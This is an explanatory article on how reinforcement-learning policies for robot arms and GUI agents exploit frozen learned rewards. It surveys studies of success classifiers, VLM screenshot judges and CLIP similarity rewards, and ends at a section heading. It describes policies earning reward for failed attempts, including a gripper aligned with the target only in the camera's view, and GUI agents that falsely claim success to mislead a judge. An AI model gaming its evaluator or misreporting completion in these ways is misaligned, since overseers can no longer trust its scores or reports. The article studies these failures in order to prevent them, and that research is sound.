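# How policies exploit frozen progress and success rewards in robot and GUI agent training

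## What a frozen learned reward is and what counts as exploiting it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called a policy, to choose actions by trial and error. A reward function scores the outcome of those actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A chess program's reward can come from the result of the game, but there is no such ready-made result for a robot arm in a kitchen or an agent that clicks and types in a computer's graphical user interface (GUI). For these tasks, developers often use a second neural network to estimate from camera images or screenshots how far the task has progressed or whether it is finished.

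Many developers train this second network once, then use it as a frozen reward model, keeping its weights and prompt fixed while the policy trains on its scores. An updated reward model keeps training alongside the policy, usually on the policy's own attempts. Freezing is convenient and takes less compute, but any mistake in the network then remains throughout training, while the algorithm optimizes the policy to get high scores from that network.

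### The training loop

Take a robot arm that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The policy receives a camera image and the instruction, outputs motor commands, receives the next image, and continues until the attempt ends. One recorded attempt is a rollout.
2. The training system stores images from the rollout, often just a handful of frames.
3. The frozen network takes in those frames together with the words "open the middle drawer" and outputs a score, say 0.7.
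4. An RL algorithm changes the policy's weights so that the actions in high-scoring rollouts become more likely. The next round starts from the changed policy.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran such a loop on a simulated drawer for 40 rounds of 126 rollouts each, a total of 5,040 rollouts in one training run.

GUI agents follow the same loop. Suppose the instruction is to block third-party cookies in a browser. The policy receives a screenshot, outputs a click or some typing, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it issues a stop action or runs out of steps. A vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes in images and text and outputs text or scores, then processes the instruction and the screenshots and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

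Work in this field often uses one of two algorithms to update the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes actions more likely when they turn out better than a learned forecast of the reward, and limits the size of each change. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a forecast.

GRPO gives each rollout an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which trains GUI agents with a VLM as the source of reward, used groups of 64. If the judge passes 16 of the 64, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If 6 of those 16 left the cookie setting unchanged and the judge missed it, they also get +1.7, and the update reinforces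 their clicks as strongly as the clicks in the rollouts that changed it.

Training of this kind often includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting policy. Luo and colleagues use the known result that the best policy under this penalty gives each rollout τ a probability proportional to π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β), where π₀(τ) is the rollout's probability under the starting policy and r(τ) is its score. With β = 0.5, the probability of a rollout that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0, rises by a factor of about 7.4. Whether the drawer opened affects how the formula reweights a rollout only through the score. Real training only approximates this formula, and it can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

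### Four kinds of reward network

The networks differ in what they take in and what they put out.

| Kind | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Progress estimator | Instruction and the video so far, or the whole video | How much of the task is done, as a fraction or a grade |
| Value function learned from video | Current image or video, with a goal in words or as a picture | How near the scene is to the goal |
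| Robot success judge | Instruction and an image or video clip | Yes or no, or a probability of success |
| Screenshot judge | Instruction and screenshots, sometimes with the agent's actions or text | Completed or not |

Progress estimators usually learn from labels based on elapsed time. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose reward model for robots, labels frame t of an expert video of T frames with progress t/T, so the fourth frame of eight counts as half done regardless of how far, for example, a drawer has moved. To correct for this, *Robometer* adds training pairs that include videos run backwards, so that undoing work lowers the score, and videos with the wrong instruction attached, which get a progress label of zero. The same network also has a success output, whose training label is 1 on the last frame of a successful video and 0 on the frames before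 it. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scale, with a model that processes the video of a whole attempt and returns a grade from 1 to 5.

A value function gives similar information, but it measures the distance left to the goal instead of the progress made so far. Liang and colleagues mention systems that train a network to estimate this distance, and a developer can then reward the policy for each reduction in it. In practice there is no sharp line between the two kinds, since a video that is 80% done is also near its end.

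A success judge only decides whether the task was done. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) trained a VLM on human verdicts to answer yes or no to a question about a short clip, of the form "Did the robot successfully {task}?" For robot tasks, the VLM judged only the first and last clips of an attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if the first showed the task not yet done and the last showed it done.

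Screenshot judges differ in what they are shown and in how their answers become rewards. Yang and colleagues give their judge every screenshot from the attempt but withhold the agent's own text, because an agent may falsely claim success and mislead the judge. They also query the VLM four times and give the reward only if all four answers agree. *VeriCUA* (2026) includes the list of actions and only the latest screenshots in its judge prompt. These choices limit which failures a judge can detect, however good the VLM is.

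### Why developers use these networks, and why they freeze them

In a simulator, a few lines of code can read a drawer's position and compare it with a threshold, but a real cabinet doesn't provide that reading. Lee and colleagues write that real-robot work usually relies instead on people labeling attempts by hand, or on hand-written reward functions that are brittle and take a long time to tune.

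On a computer, the state is stored in files and settings that a script can inspect, but every task needs its own script. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the scripted reward as F_T(S_env), where each task T has its own function F of the machine's state. It writes the screenshot reward as G(T, S_traj), where a single network G takes the task and the screenshots as input. G can be applied to any task that someone can write down. Yang and colleagues had a VLM invent more than 4,000 desktop tasks and trained on 725 of them, without a checking script for any of them. OSWorld, the desktop benchmark they tested on, has 369 tasks with hand-made checks and no training set.

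The most obvious reason to freeze a reward model is to avoid labelling. Updating it on the policy's own rollouts requires someone to label which ones succeeded, and a run like the drawer run above produces 5,040. Du and colleagues note that a new camera position or new objects in the scene typically force developers of ordinary reward models to collect new labels and retrain. They hoped that a large pretrained model would generalise well enough to avoid this. Freezing also means that the same network produces the scores in round 5 and round 35, so they can be compared on the training curve, and the policy's objective stays fixed.

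Although the network stays fixed, the images it scores change as the policy trains, and they can differ from the ones developers fitted it to. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues had to create failure examples by pairing good videos with instructions they do not satisfy and by cutting good videos short. A clip of a competent robot that stops halfway still looks different from a clip of a gripper scraping along the cabinet front. Liang and colleagues say that reward models in use are often applied to attempts far from their training data, including failures from RL exploration. According to *GIFT* (2026), a learned reward may assign arbitrary or misleading values outside its training data.

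An evaluator's random errors on unfamiliar images would do limited harm if the policy met them only by chance, but RL leads the policy to them systematically. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a high score usually goes with real quality early on, but stronger optimisation then pushes the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where superficial features dominate the score. The survey draws mostly on language models, but its argument applies to any policy that searches for high scores from an evaluator trained on finite data.

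Unfamiliar images are one of several routes to exploitation. In the drawer runs of Luo and colleagues, the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer occasionally, and training only had to make that mistake more common. With screenshot judges, the decisive fact may be missing from the screenshot, a problem that more training images would not fix. Shi and colleagues give the example of exporting a presentation as an image file, where the application window does not show whether the file exists or what it contains. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that even human evaluators struggle to judge some tasks from visible feedback alone.

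### Reward hacking, exploitation and poor teaching

The general term for these failures is reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average rewards that policy π earns under two different reward functions. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), meaning that a switch from π to π′ raises the first reward but lowers the second. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot then earns more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner values the result half as much.

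The definition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions fail to meet it only if one of them is constant. Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable in principle, but this is little help in predicting whether a given training run will go wrong. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimization as other terms in the literature for the same or closely related ideas.

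In a narrower, measurable sense, exploitation means that training increases the frequency of rollouts that score well on the reward model but fail an independent outcome measure. Such a measure checks completion without using the reward model, for instance by reading joint positions from the simulator or having a person judge the video. Exploitation can increase without overall success falling. For example, a policy can learn to open both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often, while fewer of its attempts open nothing.

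A flawed reward can also hinder training without being exploited. Suppose a judge passes real successes with probability t and every kind of failure with the same probability f. If a policy succeeds with probability p, its average reward is f + (t − f)p. As long as t exceeds f, the policy can raise that average only by succeeding more often. False positives, meaning failures that the judge scores as successes, narrow the gap between t and f, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction. Exploitation requires that f differ between kinds of failure. As a hypothetical example, suppose the judge passes 5% of attempts that open nothing and 80% of attempts that open the wrong drawer. A policy that shifts a tenth of its attempts from the first kind to the second raises its average reward by 0.075 without changing how often it opens the right drawer.

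Sparse rewards also fail when the judge rejects nearly every success. Shi and colleagues replayed 321 recorded desktop attempts and ran existing judges on them. The judge from WebRL, a system for web tasks, passed just 1 of the 171 successes and none of the 150 failures. That sample contains no false positives for a policy to exploit, but under GRPO almost every group would receive only zeros. With no variation in reward to compute an advantage from, the policy would learn almost nothing.

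Lee and colleagues report a milder case. On three simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on a learned yes-or-no reward did clearly worse than those trained on learned progress scores, although the simulator's true yes-or-no signal worked well. The learned yes-or-no reward was poor for training, but slow learning alone is not evidence that the policies exploited it.

Published evidence on exploitation falls into three grades, according to how much of the chain from score to behaviour the researchers observed.

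Grade A requires that a policy was trained on the frozen reward, that its score rose, and that an independent measure shows the reward network rewarding failures more often after training than before. A control run strengthens the evidence. Luo and colleagues, for example, trained the same starting policies with the same optimizer and budget on the simulator's own completion signal, so any extra failures under the learned reward must come from the reward.

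Grade B covers cases where researchers observed false positives during training and ended up with a poor policy, but did not show that the false positives became more frequent. Liang and colleagues report one such case on a real robot arm. RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm worked on the wrong object, which ended attempts too early and reinforced the mistake. The policy finished at 55% success, compared with 85% under Robometer, their own reward model. Exploitation probably explains part of that gap, but a coarser training signal could also explain some of it, and the final success rates are not enough to separate the two effects.

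Grade C covers errors on stored recordings, with no training. In the replay by Shi and colleagues, the *ZeroGUI* judge passed 28 of the 150 failures. These are errors a policy could exploit, but the recordings come from other agents, so they don't show whether a policy would learn to do so. For the same reason, a clean result is only weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. Offline checks do give some information about training. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out simulated episodes and the success of policies trained on it. However, policy success is the wrong measure for detecting exploitation, because high-scoring failures can rise along with it.

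## Success classifiers trained once, and classifiers updated during training

The simplest learned reward for a robot is based on the output of a binary classifier trained to tell images of the completed task from images of other situations. In 2018, five years before Du and colleagues turned a VLM into a success judge, robotics researchers were already describing how policies exploit such classifiers.

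*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), an early system for training real robot arms from camera images, uses the standard form of this reward:

r(s) = log p(success | s)

The reward is the natural logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the current state, such as a camera image, shows success. It has a maximum of 0, when the classifier outputs 1, and is about −4.6 when the classifier outputs 0.01. A failed state earns as much as a real success if the classifier gives both the same output, so the policy does best by reaching whichever is quicker. In a hypothetical 50-step attempt, suppose the classifier outputs 1 for both the real success and a false positive, and 0.01 for ordinary states. A policy that takes 40 steps to finish the task and then stays put collects a total of about −184. A policy that reaches the false positive after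 5 steps and stays there collects about −23, so training favours the second policy.

### The missing negatives

Images of success are easier to collect than negative examples. In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, a blog post on the same research, Singh (2019) writes that the negatives have to cover every part of the space that the robot could visit, because RL easily finds whatever they leave out. Images from a random policy are unlikely to provide that coverage, because a random policy rarely gets far into a task. A policy in training keeps reaching new situations, where the classifier has to extrapolate.

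Singh shows one such case on video. A robot arm has to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward is the classifier's success probability. The probability reaches 1.0 although the object is not on the marker. The arm moved "in a peculiar way", and the classifier's training data contained no negatives of that kind. Singh doesn't describe the movement further. The video shows that a trained policy reached a false positive, but not how often this happened or how the rate changed during training.

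### VICE: the policy's own states as negatives

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed a remedy called VICE, which takes the negative examples from the policy itself.

1. The user supplies examples of the finished task and no negatives. The classifier and the policy both start from random weights.
2. The policy acts, and the system stores the states it visits.
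3. The system trains the classifier to separate the user's examples, with label 1, from the policy's states, with label 0. Every visited state gets label 0, whatever it shows.
4. The RL algorithm updates the policy using the new classifier's output as reward, and the process returns to step 2.

With this training, the odd movement of the arm in Singh's video would score well at first, so the policy would repeat it. The stored states would then fill up with that movement, all labeled 0, and the next classifier update would lower its score. The policy would have to try other movements, and eventually only states resembling the user's examples would keep a good score. The procedure is similar to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones.

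A short formula shows why this removes false positives. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives and fits them perfectly, its output for a state s is

D(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + q(s))

where p₊(s) is how common the state is among the user's examples and q(s) is how common it is among the policy's states. A false positive never occurs among the user's examples, so p₊ is 0 and the output drops to 0 once the policy starts visiting it. A real network only approximates this, and it needs some time to catch up.

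Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks: a point mass moves through a small maze, a four-legged "ant" crawls to a goal 3 metres away, and a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target. They trained the fixed classifier on success states and an equal number of states from a random policy. For comparison, they also trained a policy on the simulator's true reward, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

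They also ran each method with two objectives. ALL requires success at every step, and ANY requires it at least once. The table gives the mean final distance to the goal over five runs, where lower is better.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier (ALL / ANY) | VICE (ALL / ANY) | True signal (ALL / ANY) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
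| Ant | 500 | 2.71 / 3.93 | 0.64 / 0.62 | 1.61 / 1.01 |
| Pusher, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier and the ANY objective, the ant finished farther from the goal on average than it had started. ANY is in principle the easier objective to exploit. Its value at step t is

Q_t = log(p_t + (1 − p_t) · exp(Q_{t+1}))

where p_t is the classifier's output at that step. If p_t is 1 at any moment, Q_t is log 1 = 0, the highest possible value, regardless of what follows. One false-positive frame is therefore enough, whereas ALL pays fully only if the policy stays in such states. The ant results fit this explanation, but the standard deviations (0.75 for ALL and 1.56 for ANY) are too large for five runs to settle the matter.

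The table shows that the fixed classifier was a worse reward, but it doesn't prove that policies exploited it. Fu and colleagues report the final distances but not the scores the fixed classifier gave those attempts, and they don't describe the states in which the failed policies ended up. Some of VICE's lead over the fixed classifier could also come from a "shaping" effect, meaning that the learned probabilities gave the policy useful hints before it reached the goal. Fu and colleagues use this effect to explain why VICE did better on the ant and pusher tasks than the true signal, which has no false positives to exploit.

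### The Atari comparison

Clearer early evidence comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the game score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, and the reward model learned to give the preferred clip a higher total reward, rather than to classify success. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score, so human misjudgement could not have caused failures in those runs.

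Ibarz and colleagues normally gave the reward model new comparisons and further training after every 100,000 agent steps, 500 times in total. For the frozen condition, they took the finished reward model from the best run on each game, fixed its weights and trained a new agent from scratch. These new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained with the updated model, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made learning easier.

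In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The reward model's score rose during training while the game score collapsed. Because the game score is an independent measure of the same policy's outcomes, this divergence meets the main requirements of Grade A evidence, although for games rather than robots. The published training curves cover one run per game. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the weakness to timing. Their reward models matched the true score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that is slightly mistimed.

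The result also weakens the idea that enough training makes a reward model safe to freeze. These models had been trained on 6,800 comparisons spread across a full run, and the agents trained with them had succeeded. A new agent still found errors that those comparisons had not corrected.

Updating the reward model didn't eliminate exploitation. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score dip while the updated model's reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. These episodes were temporary because clips of the new behaviour soon entered the comparisons, and the next updates lowered its reward. Exploitation persisted only with frozen models. The comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, so people didn't have to check every attempt to correct the model.

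Updating the reward model during training still required correct labels. When people labeled the clips instead of a program, the reward models for Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong no longer matched the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no such penalty, and the agent became passive. More frequent updates would only have trained the reward model to match that preference more closely.

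### Asking a person about a few images

VICE avoids human labels during training by treating everything the policy does as a failure, but Singh writes that it needs thousands of success images at the start. His group's second remedy, reinforcement learning with active goal queries (RAQ), reduces that number by occasionally asking a person whether the policy has succeeded.

1. The user supplies about 80 images of the finished task.
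2. The policy practises, and the system stores the images.
3. Now and then, the system selects an image to which the classifier gives a high probability of success, and asks the user whether it really shows the finished task.
4. The image joins the positives or the negatives according to the answer, and the classifier trains on the enlarged set.

Most images from early training are obvious failures, so labelling them would teach the classifier little. A high-scoring image is informative whether the person answers yes or no. A no corrects a false positive that the policy has already reached and would otherwise learn to repeat. If the answer is yes, the classifier gets a new example of success, perhaps from an angle or in an arrangement that the first 80 images lacked.

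Singh's group combined the two methods as VICE-RAQ, in which VICE supplied many unchecked negatives and a person supplied a few checked labels. A real robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster in slightly over an hour with 25 queries. Putting a book on a shelf and draping a cloth over a box each took under four hours and fewer than 75 queries. At least for single tasks like these, updating the classifier takes far less work than having a person judge every rollout.

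It is less certain how much of this saving comes from choosing high-scoring images. Ibarz and colleagues chose their clips at random, and they report that choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed brought no improvement and slowed training. But that method selects uncertain clips, and a false positive with an output of 1.0 may not count as uncertain.

### What updating costs

In VICE, the classifier and the policy each keep changing while the other trains against it. Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023), in *REBOOT*, encountered the resulting problems when they used VICE to train a four-fingered robot hand to turn objects into a given pose. They name instability and mode collapse as common problems of adversarial methods such as VICE. The term "mode collapse" comes from work on GANs, where the network that generates images ends up producing only a few outputs instead of covering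 the full range of real examples.

Hu and colleagues found two techniques essential to keep training stable. Mixup blends pairs of training images together with their labels, so that a mixture of 70% success image and 30% policy image has a target of 0.7. A gradient penalty adds the term

10 · (‖∇ₓD(x)‖ − 1)²

to the classifier's training loss. Here ∇ₓD(x) measures how sharply the output changes when the pixels of image x change. The penalty discourages very steep changes, so the classifier is less likely to jump from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical images. Both techniques also made the reward smoother, which helped the policy learn.

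With these measures, and with stored experience from an earlier task, the hand reached 80% success on a three-pronged object after about six hours, but it didn't exceed 30% on a toy football. Success meant the object was within 5 degrees of its target angle, so these figures don't depend on the classifier. They are for the complete system, so they don't measure how much the stabilising techniques contributed.

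Updating the classifier also complicates the reuse of old data. Many robot RL algorithms store past experience and train on it repeatedly, but a reward computed by an earlier version of the classifier may no longer match the current version's. Ibarz and colleagues therefore recomputed the reward each time they drew an experience from storage. Hu and colleagues did this for data from the same object but not from other objects, because a classifier trained on pictures of the new object would give the old data almost no reward. For those data they kept the earlier classifier's scores, so part of the reward in their system was frozen, though only for past attempts.

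Labeling every visited state as a negative causes a different problem. AIhub's *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a later real-robot system that does this, using the user's success images as positives and the policy's data as negatives. The negative labels are nearly always right early on, but once the policy starts to succeed, the system labels real successes as failures.

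Suppose a fraction k of the policy's stored images show real successes that look just like the user's examples. Under the earlier formula, the ideal classifier then outputs 1/(1 + k) for a success. The output is 0.91 when k is 0.1 and 0.56 when k is 0.8. Successes still score higher than failures, so the policy can keep learning, but a success's score falls as the policy improves. A developer therefore can't read the average score as a success rate or compare it between early and late training, as they could with a frozen model.

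The problem is worse when the policy finds only one of several ways to succeed. Suppose the user's images show a book equally often in each of five shelf slots, and 80% of the policy's stored images show it in the leftmost slot. An ideal classifier would output 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2 for that slot and 1 for a correct slot the policy never uses. The reward would then push the policy away from a correct placement. This example is hypothetical. In Singh's bookshelf experiment, the robot learned to use different slots depending on where the arm started, and usually chose the nearest.

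The original version of VICE contains a partial correction. Its classifier has the fixed form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the known probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the network only has to learn p. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p − log π. Because π already accounts for how often the policy chooses an action, the learned p doesn't have to fall when the policy chooses a successful action more often. The correction leaves out how often the policy visits each state, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their negatives are biased for this reason. *REBOOT* uses the classifier's log-probability directly as the reward, without the correction. Active queries help in another way, since each confirmed success adds a correct positive.

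### What later robot systems do

Robot developers did not use these remedies everywhere, even when they were available. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a software package for training real robot arms that offers hand-written rewards, a fixed binary classifier and VICE. The paper describes the exploitation problem and presents VICE as the answer, but its own experiments used a hand-written reward for inserting a component into a circuit board, and fixed classifiers for routing a cable into a clip and moving an object between two bins.

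The policies succeeded in all 100 evaluation trials on each task, so a fixed classifier doesn't always lead to exploitation like that in Singh's pushing video. Several features of these experiments probably helped. Each SERL policy started with 20 human demonstrations, and half of every training batch came from such data, which steered the policy towards real successes early on. For the cable task, the arm started within an area of 20 by 20 centimetres, two wrist cameras gave close-up views, and training took 31 minutes. These conditions all limit how many unfamiliar images the policy can produce before it learns the task. Luo, Hu and colleagues did not test these factors separately, and they warn that classifier rewards may not suit every setting.

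The general-purpose reward models of 2026, such as *Robometer* and *RoboReward*, also depend on negative examples that their developers prepare in advance, but these cover many tasks. Such a model has to score far more kinds of failure than a classifier for one cable and one clip, including the wrong-object attempts on a real arm to which RoboReward gave high scores. Developers still update some classifiers during training, and they have also done this with progress estimators and with reward models for GUI agents.

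## Image-text similarity rewards and the camera's point of view

An image-text similarity reward needs only a text description of the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", whereas VICE and the fixed classifiers in SERL need pictures of the finished task before training can start. A pretrained network compares the description with each camera image, and the policy gets a higher reward the more closely they match.

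The network is usually CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) or a relative of it. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training on pairs of images and captions makes the encoders produce vectors that point in similar directions for an image and its caption. CLIP outputs only these vectors, whereas the VLMs in most success judges write an answer.

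### Cosine similarity as a reward

The basic form of the reward is

R(s) = (g · v(s)) / (‖g‖ · ‖v(s)‖)

where g is the vector for the task sentence and v(s) is the vector for the camera's image of state s. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Nothing in the formula marks the point at which the task is complete. The policy earns most in whatever state matches the sentence best.

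Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward to train a simulated humanoid robot on eight poses, without adapting CLIP to the task. For each pose, they picked the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, and one of the researchers watched 100 of that policy's attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps.

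The robot succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, but never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible in the simulator. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't tell hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing.

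If that is right, a robot that stands still already gets most of the reward for crossing its arms. The policy with the highest CLIP reward failed every time, which fits this explanation. But without CLIP scores for failed attempts from early and late in training, the reward could equally have varied too little for the policy to learn from.

On the kneeling task, the largest of four CLIP models led to 100% success and the other three to 0%. Rocamonde and colleagues also compared each model's rewards with human labels on stored images, using a distance that shrinks as the two become more correlated. This distance fell smoothly as model size increased, so the offline test did not indicate the size at which success would jump from 0% to 100%.

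They also tried to remove irrelevant visual detail from the reward. The developer writes a second, neutral sentence such as "a humanoid robot", and the reward becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj v(s) + (1 − α) · v(s) − g‖²

with all vectors scaled to length 1. Here proj v(s) is the image vector projected onto the line through the neutral and the task vectors, and α sets how strongly the projection counts. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain cosine similarity. Higher values brought the kneeling reward closer to the human labels, but they didn't rescue the three poses that had failed, and values above 0.2 made those worse.

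Rocamonde and colleagues called their rewards remarkably robust as long as the model is large enough. They left tests of such rewards under optimisation pressure to later work, and advised developers to monitor trained agents independently.

### What one camera can't show

In the humanoid experiments, the kneeling policy's success depended on how the simulator showed the robot, even when the robot and the task sentence stayed the same. With the simulator's original graphics and camera, the policy succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and also fixing the camera at a slight downward angle toward the robot raised it to 100%.

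This sensitivity follows from the formula, in which the robot's state affects the reward only through the image. Two states that produce the same image get the same reward, however good the encoders are. In a simple camera model, a point at position (x, y, z), with z measured straight ahead of the lens, appears in the image at

(f · x/z, f · y/z)

where f is the focal length. Put the camera at the origin and the target 1 metre ahead, at (0, 0, 1). A gripper at (0, 0, 0.5) appears at (0, 0), exactly where the target does. The image suggests contact, but the gripper is half a metre short. The same holds for any other point on the line from the camera through the target.

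A real image contains some clues about depth. The gripper looks twice as large at half a metre from the camera as at one metre, it may hide the target, and its shadow falls in a different place. Experiments are needed to determine whether a reward model uses these clues.

Three students tested this in an unreviewed 2025 course project. They used FetchReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to move its gripper to a red target. They chose it because of a 2017 case in which a robot trained on human feedback held its gripper between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to have grasped the object. Their reward for this test was a number generated by Gemma-3, a VLM that answers in text, rather than a CLIP similarity, but the geometry is the same for both.

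Before training, the students checked how well the reward tracked the true distance between gripper and target. When the gripper and target were separated only sideways or vertically in the image, the correlation between reward and closeness was 0.6. When they were separated only in depth, it was −0.2, so the reward contained no useful information about depth.

They then trained a policy on this reward and ran it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final gripper positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's forward axis. The camera looked across the scene at 45 degrees, so a policy that lined the gripper up with the target in the camera's view but ignored depth would make correlated errors in the two horizontal directions. The measured correlation was 0.90. The gripper ended within the success distance of 0.05 units in only 7% of attempts.

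To fix this, the students rendered half of the parallel training environments from the front and half from the side. They call this randomising the camera, but there were only two fixed views. In the example above, a camera 1 metre to the side of the target would show the misplaced gripper about 27 degrees away from the target. With both views in training, the corridor disappeared, success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the target.

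Exploitation is the most likely explanation, given the position of the errors and the effect of the second view. But this is one task with few training runs, and the project's discussion gives the first success rate as 0% instead of 7%. The project also doesn't compare the number of high-scoring failures before and after training, which Grade A evidence would require. Part of the improvement could come from the second camera giving a better signal in general.

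CLIP itself did badly in the same project, but in a different way. In a small grid world where an agent has to reach a green square, CLIP gave its highest reward to the goal, but its rewards for all the other positions lay between about 0.53 and 0.58. These differences were so small that the policy had almost nothing to exploit, and it moved at random and never learned the task.

### Videos from several sides

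Robotics researchers still use similarity rewards. Luo and colleagues included one in *CriticHack*, where a model called LIV compared the last camera frame with the instruction. Other recent work tries to fix these rewards' reliance on a single image from one viewpoint.

*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for single images is highest in the one pose that best matches the sentence. For "running", the policy does best by repeating the pose that looks most like running, although running requires the legs to alternate. A second camera alone would not solve this problem. The paper also notes that a robot's limbs hide one another from some angles, and that views from the front often score higher for the same behaviour.

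Their method scores short videos instead of single images, taken from four directions 90 degrees apart. A frozen video-text model compares each video with the task sentence. A second network then learns which robot states, described by joint angles and similar readings, occur in the higher-scoring videos. Its output f(s) gives the policy a bonus, the average of

log σ(f(s) − f(s′))

over states s′ from the best-scoring videos so far, where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This bonus can't exceed 0, and it levels off. If f(s) rises from 4 points below the stored states to their level, the bonus rises by about 3.3. Another 4 points add less than 0.7. The policy therefore gains little from pushing the score ever higher, and the simulator's ordinary task reward, which it also receives, matters more as it improves.

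The method reportedly did better than the reward of Rocamonde and colleagues and a video-based reward called RoboCLIP across 19 simulated tasks, nine with a humanoid and ten with a robot arm. These comparisons measure task performance, not how often a failure scored well. The second network keeps learning from the policy's own behaviour, as an updated reward model does, but its training targets still come from the frozen video-text model. If that model wrongly scores some behaviour as a success from all four sides, further updates will only train the second network to reproduce the error.

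### Rewards far from the goal

The most detailed study of false positives from similarity rewards, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), uses agents trained in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to collect keys and leave a series of rooms. In Minigrid, the agent has to visit objects in a maze in a given order. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game like Minecraft. The games rarely give rewards of their own, so the agents also received a similarity reward for following a written walkthrough, which has 97 instructions in Montezuma's Revenge.

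Of the two versions of the reward tested, Pixl2R compares the current instruction with the latest frame, and ELLM- compares it with a short stretch of play. In both, the system moves on to the next instruction once the agent has collected a total reward of 2.0 for the current one. An agent earning 0.25 per step would therefore move on to the next instruction after eight steps, even if it had done nothing the current one asked for.

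The reward models did reasonably well in offline tests. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned them on expert play, using about 80,000 examples for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 handmade ones for Montezuma's Revenge. On test examples, 83% of the matches that Pixl2R accepted in Montezuma's Revenge were correct, compared with 98% in Crafter.

Yet the models still gave high similarity scores when the researchers altered the examples so that clip and instruction no longer matched. They played clips backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two steps or cut one step out. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. Similar wording can produce similar vectors even when the outcomes differ, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". The similarity score also depends little on whether every part of an instruction was carried out, or in what order.

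The same weakness appeared during training. Heat maps of Montezuma's Revenge show that agents earned rewards across large areas of the rooms, not just at the goals, including for falling off cliffs. Agents also tended to repeat the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in the right direction, and to skip harder ones that required good timing. In the games without a fixed view, the researchers measured how many steps separated each reward from the moment the agent reached the goal, and found that many rewards came too early. In Minigrid, many successes also went unrewarded, probably because its abstract shapes look nothing like the photographs CLIP was trained on.

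In all three games, agents trained with either reward performed worse than agents trained with PPO and no similarity reward. This is Grade B evidence because the heat maps show false positives during training but not whether they became more frequent. The Crafter result is also hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues found that the fixed walkthrough itself held agents back, since it had no instructions for zombie attacks. Even a perfect reward for following it might have lowered the score.

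### False positives compared with missed successes

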